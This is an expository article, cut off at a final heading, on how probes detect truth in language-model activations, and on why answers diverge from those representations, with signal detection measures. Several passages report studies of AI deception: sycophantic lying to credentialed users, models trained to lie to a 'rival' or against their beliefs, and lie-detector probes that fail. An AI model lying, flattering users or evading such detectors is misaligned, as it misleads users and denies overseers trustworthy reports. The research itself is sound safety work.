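# The gap between what language models represent as true and what they say, in base, chat and reasoning models

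## Activations, answers and the stages of training

A large language model is a program that continues text. To produce each word, it computes many thousands of numbers, called activations, which researchers can record. A simple classifier trained on these recordings, called a probe, can often detect whether a statement in the prompt is true, or whether the model's own answer is right, even when the model answers incorrectly. This gap matters for correcting wrong answers, because a model that lacks the information needs a different fix from one that contains the information but doesn't output it.

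Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, gives an unusually clear example of this gap. He tested six open-weight base models, which anyone can download and which have so far learned only to predict text. He showed them statements about geography that all contained a "not", such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", and asked whether each was true or false, ending the prompt with "Answer:". Half the statements were true. Two of the models, OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B (7B means 7 billion parameters), answered "False" almost every time, so they were right only about half the time. Yet a probe on the activations at the position where the answer forms separated the true statements from the false ones perfectly. The base versions of Qwen3 8B and OLMo 3 7B answered the same questions without trouble.

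The usual score for such a probe is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and a value below 0.5 means that false statements score higher more often than true ones. AUROC ignores where the cut-off between "true" and "false" lies, so a model that answers "False" to everything could still reach 1 if it leaned less towards "False" on every true statement than on any false one. The two failing models ranked the statements poorly. OLMo 2's leaning followed the truth only weakly, and Apertus leaned more towards "True" on the false statements.

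### From a prompt to an answer

A model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In a model the size of OLMo 2 7B the list has about 4,000 entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 in this case. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe each layer as a pair of additions to the vector at each position:

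$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{attention}_i^{l} + \text{feedforward}_i^{l}$$

Here $x_i^l$ is the activation at position $i$ after layer $l$. The attention term brings in information only from position $i$ and earlier positions. The feed-forward term works on one position at a time. A prompt of 40 tokens in a 32-layer model produces 1,280 activation vectors, and a probe can use any of them.

Because attention only looks backwards, the activations at the word "not" in the Bokaro sentence can hold nothing about China. The truth of the sentence cannot exist anywhere before its last words. After that it still has to travel, since the model takes its answer from a single vector, the one at the last position after the last layer. Multiplying this vector by a fixed table of weights, the unembedding matrix, gives one score, or logit, for every word in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns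 the scores into probabilities:

$$P(w) = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

where $z_w$ is the logit of word $w$. The program then picks or samples a word.

That last vector can contain information about truth that doesn't affect the answer, as a made-up example shows. Suppose activations had two entries instead of 4,000, with true statements producing (2, 5) and false ones producing (−2, 5), and the score for "True" minus the score for "False" were the negative of the second entry. The difference would be −5 for every statement, so the model would always answer "False", even though a probe using the first entry would classify every statement correctly. The direction that separates true statements from false ones need not line up with the direction that separates the word "True" from the word "False". Researchers call the computation that has to connect them the readout.

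Information about truth can also be lost earlier. It may never be carried from the statement to later positions, or a late layer may overwrite it. In Laubrock's case, the probe was applied at the last position, two thirds of the way up the stack, so the information had already reached the end of the prompt, but the model still did not use it in its answer.

A small part of a model's representation of a concept can affect its output much more than the rest does. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 study of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, researchers extracted a vector for a concept and split it in two. One part, with only 6–7% of the vector's variance, lay along directions that, averaged over many contexts, make the model more likely to produce particular words. The researchers then asked the model to think of, say, a sport and name it, and swapped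 the vector for a different sport into the activations before the model answered. Swapping only the small part put the new sport among the model's five most likely words in 59% of trials, while swapping only the large remainder at the same strength did so in 5%.

In another test from the same study, the prompt contained a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" along those word-producing directions. The model then answered "French" when asked to name the language, but still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. So information can affect a model's behaviour by one route while the model's report of that information depends on another. These results concern concepts in one heavily trained assistant and do not show that truth behaves the same way in a small base model, but they do make Laubrock's result less strange.

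### What each stage of training rewards

Training shapes both a model's activations and its answers, and it proceeds in stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) is a useful example because it released a checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, from every stage. Olmo 3 Base learned from up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text in its main pretraining phase. It was the starting point for Olmo 3 Instruct, a chat model that answers directly, and Olmo 3 Think, a reasoning model that writes a long chain of thought before its answer. Both models went through supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which together make up post-training. A separate branch, RL-Zero, applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

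The ordinary versions of these training signals all score text and contain no term that compares the answer with the activations. A model therefore learns to report what it represents only if doing so raises the score.

**Pretraining** rewards a model for giving more probability to the word that came next in a document. Tracking what is true helps it predict an encyclopedia, but for a page of folk remedies, it helps more to track what people commonly write. Pretraining therefore encourages a base model to compute the truth of many statements, but does not generally encourage it to output the truth. The model also treats a question as the start of a document, which may continue with something other than an answer. Laubrock's two Gemma 3 base models put only 18–32% of their probability on the words "True" and "False".

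The distinction between base and post-trained models has also become less clear. Ettinger and colleagues mixed instruction data and thinking traces into a later phase of OLMo 3's base training. This may have helped the base model with the negated statements, but a comparison with OLMo 2 cannot isolate the cause.

**Supervised fine-tuning** trains the model to give high probability to the assistant's side of example conversations. If the examples include true-or-false questions with correct answers, and the model already represents which statements are true, then using that representation to answer is an easy way to reduce the training loss. But the examples can also contain facts that the model does not represent, and training on these rewards confident assertions that its internal representations don't support. If the examples never call for a certain kind of judgment, fine-tuning does not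 directly train the model to get that judgment right.

**Preference training** rewards whatever a rater prefers. In direct preference optimization (DPO), the model learns from pairs of answers to favour the one the rater preferred. In the older method, a separate reward model learns from human preferences and then scores new answers. Raters can be models as well as people. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the roughly 260,000 preference pairs for the 7B Olmo 3 Instruct model include pairs that a GPT model judged. A rater who checks facts will reward true reports, but one who cannot check them, or who likes to hear agreement, may reward a pleasant falsehood. The model can then learn to write falsehoods while still representing the truth.

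**Verifiable rewards** come from a program that checks the output, for instance by comparing a sum with the known result or by running tests on code. The handbook *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends them where they are available, because a learned reward model is only an approximation and training can exploit its errors. Checkers can also miss errors. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies a model that must judge whether a program has a bug. If the model answers "BUGGY", it has to supply an input on which the program fails, which a test can confirm. No test can confirm "CORRECT", because a program can pass every available test and still have a bug. If training rewards "CORRECT" anyway, it also rewards that answer for every buggy program that the tests miss. Whether training then favours the true verdict depends on the size of each reward and on how often the model finds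 a working counterexample.

### Three questions, three kinds of probe

Whether a statement is true, whether the model's answer is right, and which answer the model is about to give are separate matters, and it is easy to run them together. The model that always answers "False" pulls them apart:

| Statement | Is the statement true? | Model's answer | Is the answer right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The city of Bokaro is not in China. | yes | False | no |
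| The city of Bokaro is not in India. | no | False | yes |

A **truth probe** learns to predict the "Is the statement true?" column. Its labels come from facts about the world, so they are the same for every model. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) cautions that truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is, rather than anything like belief.

A **correctness probe** predicts from a model's activations whether its answer is right. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) let a model answer freely, marked each answer against a reference, and trained a linear classifier on the activations to predict the mark. The labels are specific to that model, because other models make different mistakes. The probe's performance depends a good deal on which token's activations it uses. For Mistral-7b-instruct, a chat model, on the trivia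 questions of TriviaQA, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.76 at the end of the question, 0.85 at the tokens that spell out the answer itself, and 0.71 at the last token of the response.

An **answer probe** is trained to predict the "Model's answer" column, whether or not that answer is correct. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (*Reasoning Theater*, 2026) trained such probes on two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, to predict which of four options the model would finally choose while it was still writing its chain of thought. Linear probes on single tokens did hardly better than chance, but probes that pooled activations over many tokens succeeded, so a failed probe does not prove that the activations lack the information.

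In the table, the model gives the same answer on every row, so an answer probe has nothing to learn, and its answer is right exactly when the statement is false. If a model instead gets every row right, its answers always match the truth, and we can't tell which of the two a probe has learned. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how badly this can mislead. It trained Gemma-2-9B to report a secret bit (a 0 or a 1) truthfully to an "ally" and falsely to a "rival". A truth probe fitted only on the ally conversations scored an AUROC of 0.006 on the rival ones, which means it ranked true and false almost exactly backwards. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. The prompt stated the bit outright, so this is an easy case for finding the truth, but the same ambiguity arises whenever a model's answers are all correct.

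Correctness probes may be detecting the model's opinion of its answer rather than whether the answer is right. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) asked four chat models whether they believed their own answers and picked out the cases where that judgment was confident but mistaken. Lu built a probe from the average difference in activations between right and wrong answers in one subject, either mathematics or film trivia, and applied it to the other. In all eight comparisons, the probe tended to rank wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that it rejected. A good score on ordinary questions therefore does not establish what a probe measures. Because Lu selected these conflicts on purpose, the results do not show how often correctness probes go wrong in ordinary use.

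### Where the question came from

Early work on this question dates from 2021 to 2023 and used models that are now long out of date. In 2021 Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans built TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, and found that models often repeated the falsehoods people write. In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues asked models for the probability that their own answers were correct, and these probabilities were fairly well calibrated. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) reviews the truth probes that appeared around the same time. Collin Burns and colleagues used logical consistency to extract a truth signal without labels. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell found truth signals in activations. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark subtracted the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones and took the result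 as a truth direction. Laubrock's geographic statements come from their collection.

TruthfulQA still produces some of the widest gaps. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes reached an AUROC of 0.80–0.94 on it, while scores computed from the models' outputs reached only 0.44–0.64. The gap largely disappeared on three more standard question sets, where asking Qwen2-7B for the probability that an answer was true gave an AUROC of 0.93–0.95, about the same as the 0.91–0.97 from its activations.

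## What a truth probe picks up

Each of these scores comes from a small classifier. What the classifier detects depends on its training statements, the place in the model where it takes its input and the method used to fit it. Marks and Tegmark (2023) chose all three with unusual care in *The Geometry of Truth*, and many later studies reuse their data.

### Building a probe from labelled statements

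Marks and Tegmark studied Meta's LLaMA-2 models using sets of very simple statements. Each of these sets followed one template: "The city of [city] is in [country]", "The Spanish word '[word]' means '[English word]'", or "x is larger than y". Other sets added "not", "and" or "or". They used uncontroversial facts so that the labels were certain and the models had very likely learned them.

*The Geometry of Truth* chose where to train its probes using activation patching, which replaces activations in one run of the model with those from another. One prompt asked for a verdict on the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada". The other had "Toronto" instead of "Chicago", which makes the statement true. The experiment copied a single activation from the Toronto run into the Chicago run, measured how far the answer moved from FALSE towards TRUE, and repeated this for every token and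 layer. In LLaMA-2-13B, three places mattered: the city name, the end of the statement (including its full stop), and the last position in the prompt. The paper trained its probes at the end of the statement because by then the model has processed the whole claim but has not yet produced a verdict.

The simplest probe scores a new activation $x$ by how far it lies along their truth direction $\theta$, where $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ are the average activations of the true and the false statements:

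$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-, \qquad p(x) = \sigma(\theta^\top x)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts the score to a number between 0 and 1. Logistic regression uses the same kind of formula but searches for the weights that make the correct labels most probable. The two methods can disagree. For example, suppose another made-up model has two-entry activations, to which a true statement contributes (1, 0) and a false one (−1, 0), while a European city contributes (2, 2) and any other city (−2, −2).

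| Statement | Activation | Score along (2, 0) | Score along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (3, 2) | 6 | 1 |
| Lima is in Peru (true) | (−1, −2) | −2 | 1 |
| Paris is in Spain (false) | (1, 2) | 2 | −1 |
| Lima is in Chile (false) | (−3, −2) | −6 | −1 |

The true statements average (1, 0) and the false ones (−1, 0), so the difference of means is (2, 0). A probe using this direction with a cut-off at zero misclassifies two of the four statements, because the continent also affects their scores. Its AUROC is 0.75, since the true statement scores higher in three of the four true–false pairs. Logistic regression gives the direction (1, −1), which cancels the continent's effect and classifies all four statements correctly.

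But (2, 0) better describes how this model stores truth. Adding it to the activation for "Paris is in Spain" gives (3, 2), the activation for "Paris is in France", and no multiple of (1, −1) does that. The direction that classifies best can differ from the direction along which the model represents the feature. Marks and Tegmark therefore kept $\theta$ as the truth direction and corrected only the classifier, using $\sigma(\theta^\top \Sigma^{-1} x)$, where $\Sigma$ measures how activations vary among statements with the same label. In the example (with a little random scatter, so that $\Sigma$ has an inverse), this turns the classifier's direction to roughly (1, −1). They applied the correction only to new statements from the same set as the training data.

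In the 13B and 70B models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers classified more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly.

### A probe without labels

Labels restrict a probe's training to questions that somebody can already answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without them. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each yes-no question into two texts, one answered "Yes" and the other "No", of which exactly one is true. It subtracts the average activation from each group, to remove the difference between the words "Yes" and "No" themselves. A probe then gives the two texts probabilities of being true, $p^+$ and $p^-$, and training minimises the average of

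$$L = \left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term penalises probabilities that do not add up to one. The second stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Neither term depends on which statements are true, so the formula can't determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues used whichever labelling had the higher accuracy.

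Averaged over five older models and ten datasets, the method reached 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for the models' own answers, corrected for a lean towards one label. Logistic regression trained on labels reached 83.7%. When a series of wrongly answered questions came before the prompt, the accuracy of one model's answers (UnifiedQA) fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the method's accuracy did not fall. It is less clear that the model was imitating the wrong answers, because correct answers in the same place affected models in much the same way.

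*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) tested the method on LLaMA 30B with plain sentences and their negations. The loss fell nearly to zero, but accuracy stayed between 50% and 57%, where 50% is the lowest possible score. In the last layer, the probe gave sentences without a negation 0.97 on average and sentences with one 0.04. It had learned to detect the word "not", which also satisfies the formula. Subtracting the averages should have prevented the probe from detecting the word, but it did not.

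A better way of hiding it might fix this case, but the general problem is harder. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) summarises a proof by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues that for any probe of this kind, there is an arbitrary probe with the same loss. Farquhar's experiments also showed that unsupervised probes miss the truth when another feature is more prominent.

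### Negation, layers and stronger models

Probes trained with labels also failed on negated sentences. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell's probes, which are small neural networks, on LLaMA 30B. With no negated sentences in the training data, the probes classified 81–83% of scientific facts correctly but only 37–41% of negated facts, worse than guessing. When they added the facts in their positive form and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, accuracy on the negated facts rose to only 53–60%.

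Marks and Tegmark suggest that such a probe might detect whether terms are associated, rather than whether a statement is true. "Beijing" and "China" are associated both in "Beijing is in China", which is true, and in "Beijing is not in China", which is false. A probe that measured association would do well on positive statements and get the negated ones backwards. Training on both kinds removes the correlation between association and truth, and probes trained that way did generalise better.

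What a probe picks up also depends on the layer it is trained on. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model, using positive statements about cities. From layer 4 on, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of that kind. But up to layer 10 they scored an AUROC near 0 on the negated versions, ranking false statements above true ones almost every time. This problem disappeared in the middle layers. At layer 7, a direction that flips with negation accounted for about 38% of the variance related to truth, and a direction that ignores negation for about 10%. By layer 12 each accounted for about 33%, and after that the direction that ignores negation accounted for the larger share.

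More capable models also represent truth more consistently. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on positive statements about six topics and tested them on the negations, counting any AUROC above 0.5 as a success. Llama-2-7B failed even this lenient test on all six topics. Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B passed on four, the Llama-3.1-70B base model on five, and its chat version on all six. In the stronger models, the type of probe made hardly any difference. Bao and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency Levinstein and Herrmann attributed to the probes lies in the models.

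This reply is plausible, but it doesn't settle the case of LLaMA 30B, which Bao and colleagues did not test. They also probed only one layer per model. For Llama-3.1-8B, this was layer 12 or 13, where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions mixed, so some of the failures might disappear a few layers higher up. A separate control is more decisive. When Bao and colleagues replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers, probes scored 0.50–0.58 on statements about animals, compared with 1.0 for the real model, so the probes were detecting something the model had learned in pretraining.

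### Prompts and context

Asking a model to judge a statement changes the truth direction. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with the same statements placed after the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the two truth directions were almost at right angles, and probes trained on the bare statements did much worse on the questions at some layers. Different wordings of the question gave similar directions. So a probe trained on bare statements, as in much of the early work, may be a poor guide to what a model represents when it is asked a question.

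Probes sometimes transferred better when the prompt asked for a judgment. A probe trained on two-step sums, such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48", transferred weakly to bare statements about cities but reached 0.96 with such a prompt. Harder claims remained a problem with or without it. On statements like "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities, a probe trained on that task reached 0.82, while one trained on the two-city version reached only 0.57. The models had at most 9 billion parameters, and the study did not check whether they could answer the counting questions correctly.

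A probe's output also depends on earlier sentences, and up to a point it should. If a passage says that children are playing in water, a model ought to give more credence to the claim that they are wet. Schouten and colleagues measured the effect of such premises on school science questions with Llama-2-7B. Their probes responded to relevant premises, but the ones trained without premises responded about as much to premises that were unrelated or made of random characters. When the training data included premises, the response to these irrelevant ones fell to about half to two thirds of the response to relevant ones. Instruction tuning also had an effect on OLMo-7B. In its later layers, the tuned version was more likely than the base model to represent as true whatever the context asserted, even against its own evaluation.

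### One truth direction or many

If directions vary this much, perhaps there is no general truth direction at all. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that general and specialised directions exist side by side. Most of their experiments use Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a chat model, and five types of truth:

- definitional ("A triangle has three sides")
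- empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level")
- logical ("If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C")
- fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor")
- ethical (whether an action is wrong).

Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote about 1,200 claims for each of the first four types. Half were false, and it made them false in different ways so that the word "not" would not reliably identify them. The ethical examples came from an existing dataset.

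They added two kinds of lying. For sycophantic lying, they first recorded the model's answers to multiple-choice science questions, then asked again as a user with impressive credentials who preferred a different answer. They counted it as a lie if the model switched to the user's answer. In the control cases, the question and user biography were the same but the model kept its original answer. For expectation-inverted lying, the prompt was "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". A false statement does what the user asked, so they counted true statements as lies.

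The probes were logistic regressions on activations at layer 33, averaged over the tokens of the model's reply. All scored above 0.95 on the kind of data they were trained on. Probes trained on any one of the five types also worked well on the other four, but they scored about 0.55 on both kinds of lying, barely better than guessing. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on the five types, so it tended to rank true statements below false ones.

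The score of 0.28 suggests that the probe learned a mixture of literal truth and a general form of honesty, with literal truth as the larger part. The labels in the inverted set are the opposite of literal truth, so a probe that learned only literal truth from that set would score near 0 on ordinary facts, while one that learned only general honesty would score near 1.

A single probe trained on all the domains did well on each of them. Ying and colleagues take this as proof that a general direction exists and that training on one domain fails to find it. They then repeatedly trained a probe, removed its direction from the activations and trained another. The first direction they found classified between 85% and 100% of the statements correctly, depending on the domain. After they removed the shared directions, each domain still had directions that worked well on its own statements and hardly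 at all on those from other domains.

This shows that general directions exist geometrically, but not that the model uses them. A linear probe in 8,192 dimensions can add several specialised directions together to get one that works everywhere. Ying and colleagues suggest this, partly because steering along the general direction made factual answers slightly worse. They also warn that a broadly trained probe may still miss a new kind of deception.

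To explain which probes transfer, they compared the directions of two probes, $w_A$ and $w_B$, with a measure called Mahalanobis cosine similarity:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

This time $\Sigma$ is the covariance of all the test activations. Without it, the formula would be the ordinary cosine between the directions, which counts every dimension equally. Fewer than 100 of the 8,192 dimensions contain most of the variation, so the ordinary cosine is mostly noise. The version with $\Sigma$ explained 98% of the variance in transfer scores, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

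The formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test statements. For the two directions in the table about Paris and Lima it gives 0.45, while their ordinary cosine is 0.71. This makes the 98% a little less surprising, because a probe trained on the test domain is nearly perfect there, and any other probe whose scores correlate with its scores must also rank the statements well. The calculation needs a probe trained on the test domain, so it can help explain a failure but not predict one where nobody has labels. Poulis and colleagues used the ordinary cosine, which is a reason to be cautious about the right angles they reported and to give more weight to the drop in their transfer scores.

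### Truth or common opinion

Levinstein and Herrmann argue that a probe for "true and commonly believed" would score just as well as a probe for truth, and that better fitting cannot fix this. Researchers can only label statements whose truth is settled, and almost all of those are also widely believed, easy to check online and accepted by scientists. Requiring logical consistency doesn't rule out such a probe either, because the probabilities that a statement is "true and commonly believed" and that it is "false or not commonly believed" also add up to one.

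Their second worry is that a probe may extract correct verdicts from activations that the model never uses as verdicts. They compare this to an uncle whose stock tips are always wrong. His nephew can make excellent forecasts by reversing the tips, but the uncle doesn't believe those forecasts and keeps investing based on his own.

The same two philosophers, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), later turned these worries into four requirements in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. They argue that the better an internal representation meets these requirements, the more sense it makes to call it a belief. *Accuracy* means that the representation is mostly right where the model ought to know the answer. *Coherence* means that a statement and its negation get opposite verdicts, paraphrases get the same verdict, and this consistency extends to statements combined with "and" or "or". *Uniformity*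 means that the same decoding method works for every subject, including cities and numbers. *Use* means that the model uses the representation to produce its output. Uniformity is partly a matter of convenience, since a model could track truth differently in each subject, in a way that nobody could decode in a new one.

Evidence that models use the truth direction a probe finds comes from changing their activations. Marks and Tegmark added the direction to the activations of false statements and subtracted it from those of true ones. They scored the effect on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model treats false statements as true with the same confidence as true ones, or the reverse. In LLaMA-2-13B, the difference between the mean activations of true and false statements, taken from statements about cities and their negations, scored 0.85 for turning false into true and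 0.97 for the reverse. The direction from logistic regression scored only 0.33 and 0.52, although it classified statements about as well. Schouten and colleagues shifted the activations of a premise in Llama-2-13B, which lowered the probability of statements that followed from it by up to about ten percentage points.

So the model does use something along these directions, but it need not be truth. Marks and Tegmark also computed a direction from text that was unrelated to facts and ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. This direction was poor at telling true statements from false ones, yet it scored 0.70 and 0.54 in the same experiment. It may have worked because the test statements were Spanish translations, where likelihood and truth are strongly correlated (0.95 in LLaMA-2-70B).

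Marks and Tegmark were able to test whether their probes detect likely text rather than truth. For negated translations, the correlation between likelihood and truth is −0.89, because the most natural word after "does not mean" is one that makes the statement false. Probes trained on likely text did worse than chance on these statements. Marks and Tegmark infer that the models represent something about truth beyond the plausibility of the text, but they concede that their statements cannot separate "true" from "commonly believed" or "verifiable".

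Two results from the other studies bear on this, though neither study set out to test it. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on random one-step sums, and it averaged 0.96 on bare city statements, including negated ones. Few people have ever asserted that 37 + 15 = 52, so the probe can hardly have learned popularity from such sums. But the probes that Ying and colleagues trained on real facts also worked on fiction. Peter Pan isn't real, but any informed person would say that he can fly. Perhaps the shared direction is closer to "what a well-informed source would say" than to either truth or popularity.

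A direct test needs statements on which truth and opinion disagree, such as popular misconceptions and surprising facts. The probe should train only on statements where the two agree, so that it cannot learn the difference. The test also needs separate evidence that the model has the right information, such as success on problems that depend on it. Otherwise the model may share the misconception, and a good truth probe would look like an opinion probe. Shifting the activations should also change more than whether the model answers "TRUE". Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that must recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple for a walk in the rain. If the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" moves towards false, it should start recommending the newspaper.

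Existing probes have done badly on some recent tests that separate truth from what a model is saying or pretending. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters who reject established facts, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the eight probes tested failed, particularly at telling a character's correct answers from its incorrect ones. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) points out that some models can mislead people without stating anything false, which a probe for falsehood is not designed to catch.

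Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 reasoning models to say the opposite of what they believed, and checked their chains of thought for the hidden beliefs. Detectors based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie. A judge that read the chain of thought still had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney's check favoured beliefs that show up in the chain of thought.

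## Scoring the internal signal and the answer on one scale

Subtracting a model's accuracy from a probe's accuracy doesn't measure how much information the model fails to use, even when the probe detects the right thing, because the two accuracies also depend on where each cut-off between "true" and "false" lies. Fitting a probe to labelled statements gives it a sensible cut-off, whereas the model's cut-off depends on its training and the wording of the prompt. Comparing a probe's AUROC with the model's accuracy is worse, since only the accuracy depends on a cut-off.

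Psychologists had the same problem with human judges, and they address it with signal detection theory, which took its modern form in the early 1950s. The theory uses one number for how well a judge tells two kinds of item apart and another for how far the judge leans towards one answer.

### Sensitivity and criterion

An entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains the theory with a memory test. People study 25 faces, then see them again mixed with 25 new ones, and call each face "old" or "new". One person says "old" to 84% of the old faces (the hit rate, $H$) and to 16% of the new ones (the false-alarm rate, $F$), and gets 84% of the answers right. Another says "old" to 98% of the old faces and 50% of the new ones, and gets 74% right. The two may differ only in how readily they say "old", although the first person's higher score suggests a better memory.

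The theory assumes that every face produces some degree of familiarity, higher on average for old faces, and that a person says "old" when the familiarity exceeds a certain level, the criterion. If familiarity follows a normal curve with the same spread for old and new faces, two formulas separate the person's memory from the person's leaning. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give them as

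$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(H) + \Phi^{-1}(F)\right]$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal curve below $x$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. The sensitivity $d'$ is the distance between the average old face and the average new face, in standard deviations. The criterion $c$ is measured from the midpoint between those averages, and a negative value means a lean towards "yes" (here, "old").

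For the person with 84% hits and 16% false alarms, $d'$ is 0.99 − (−0.99), or about 2, and $c$ is 0. For the other person, $d'$ is 2.05 − 0, again about 2, and $c$ is about −1. Their memories are equally good. Moving the criterion further shows how misleading accuracy can become:

| Criterion $c$ | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 16% | 84% | 2 |
| −1 | 98% | 50% | 74% | 2 |
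| −3 | nearly 100% | 98% | 51% | 2 |

People show a milder version of this when they deny having seen something. In *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025), volunteers were doing a task with a cross on a screen when a red line appeared without warning. Of those who then said they had noticed nothing unusual, 64% still picked the correct side when they had to choose between left and right. In another experiment, 71% of the people who saw an extra shape reported it, and so did 7% of the people who saw none. These rates give a $c$ of 0.45, a bias towards answering "no". As a group, these people had more visual information than their yes-or-no answers revealed.

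### The logit margin

The formulas fail for a judge who gives the same answer every time. If a model says YES to everything, $H$ and $F$ are both 1, and $\Phi^{-1}(1)$ is infinite. Stanislaw and Todorov report that most researchers then set $d'$ to 0 by convention. This hides whether the model came closer to saying NO on the false items, which is what a researcher wants to know here.

A language model allows a direct check, because its scores for both words are available before it picks one. The logit margin is the difference between them:

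$$m = z_{\text{YES}} - z_{\text{NO}} = \log\frac{P(\text{YES})}{P(\text{NO})}$$

The two expressions are equal because the softmax denominator cancels. A model restricted to these two words answers YES whenever $m$ is above zero, so zero is its criterion. Adding 3 to every margin could turn all its answers into YES but would not change the order of the items.

The margin therefore has an AUROC of its own, which researchers can set beside the probe's. Under the same normal-curve assumption, AUROC and $d'$ are two versions of one number:

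$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

A $d'$ of 2 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.92, and a $d'$ of 0 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.5. Laubrock uses $d'$ to score both his probes and his models' answers. On the negated statements about cities, the probes reached a $d'$ of 4.54 in every base model, the highest value that 748 pairs of statements allow. The margin had a $d'$ of 0.80 in OLMo 2's base model and −0.88 in Apertus's. Both models leaned extremely towards "False", with criteria of 2.6 and 3.0 respectively.

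The negative value is important because a lean cannot produce it. A lean adds the same amount to every margin, so at worst it makes all the answers identical. A $d'$ of −0.88 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.27. Stanislaw and Todorov name two causes of negative values in people, sampling error and confusing the response buttons. Sampling error is unlikely with 748 pairs, and when Laubrock put the statement before the question, the value for Apertus fell to −2.13. Something correlated with false statements must have pushed the answer towards "True". A likely candidate is the association between city and country, though Laubrock did not check whether it predicted the answers to individual statements.

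A score can also fall below chance when a rule that works on one kind of text is applied to another. Laubrock trained probes to separate AI-written from human-written German newspaper text, then applied them unchanged to short chat messages. The probes ranked the messages slightly backwards, with a median $d'$ of about −0.5, because features typical of AI text in newspapers were typical of human text in the chats. A model that used one fixed rule for both kinds of text would likewise do well on one and badly on the other, without reversing the rule.

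Signal detection theory predicts that a hint about how common each answer is should move the criterion $c$ but not change the sensitivity $d'$. Laubrock tested this in language models by telling them that either 20% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. The criterion moved in 48 of 72 comparisons, always towards "AI". In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer whatever the hint, so the criterion could not move further. Sensitivity changed by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction, though in 28 comparisons the change was larger than chance would explain. The separation between $c$ and $d'$ is therefore approximate, and a difference in $d'$ of 0.1 or 0.2 between two models means little if their prompts also differed.

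### A model that answers YES 1,200 times

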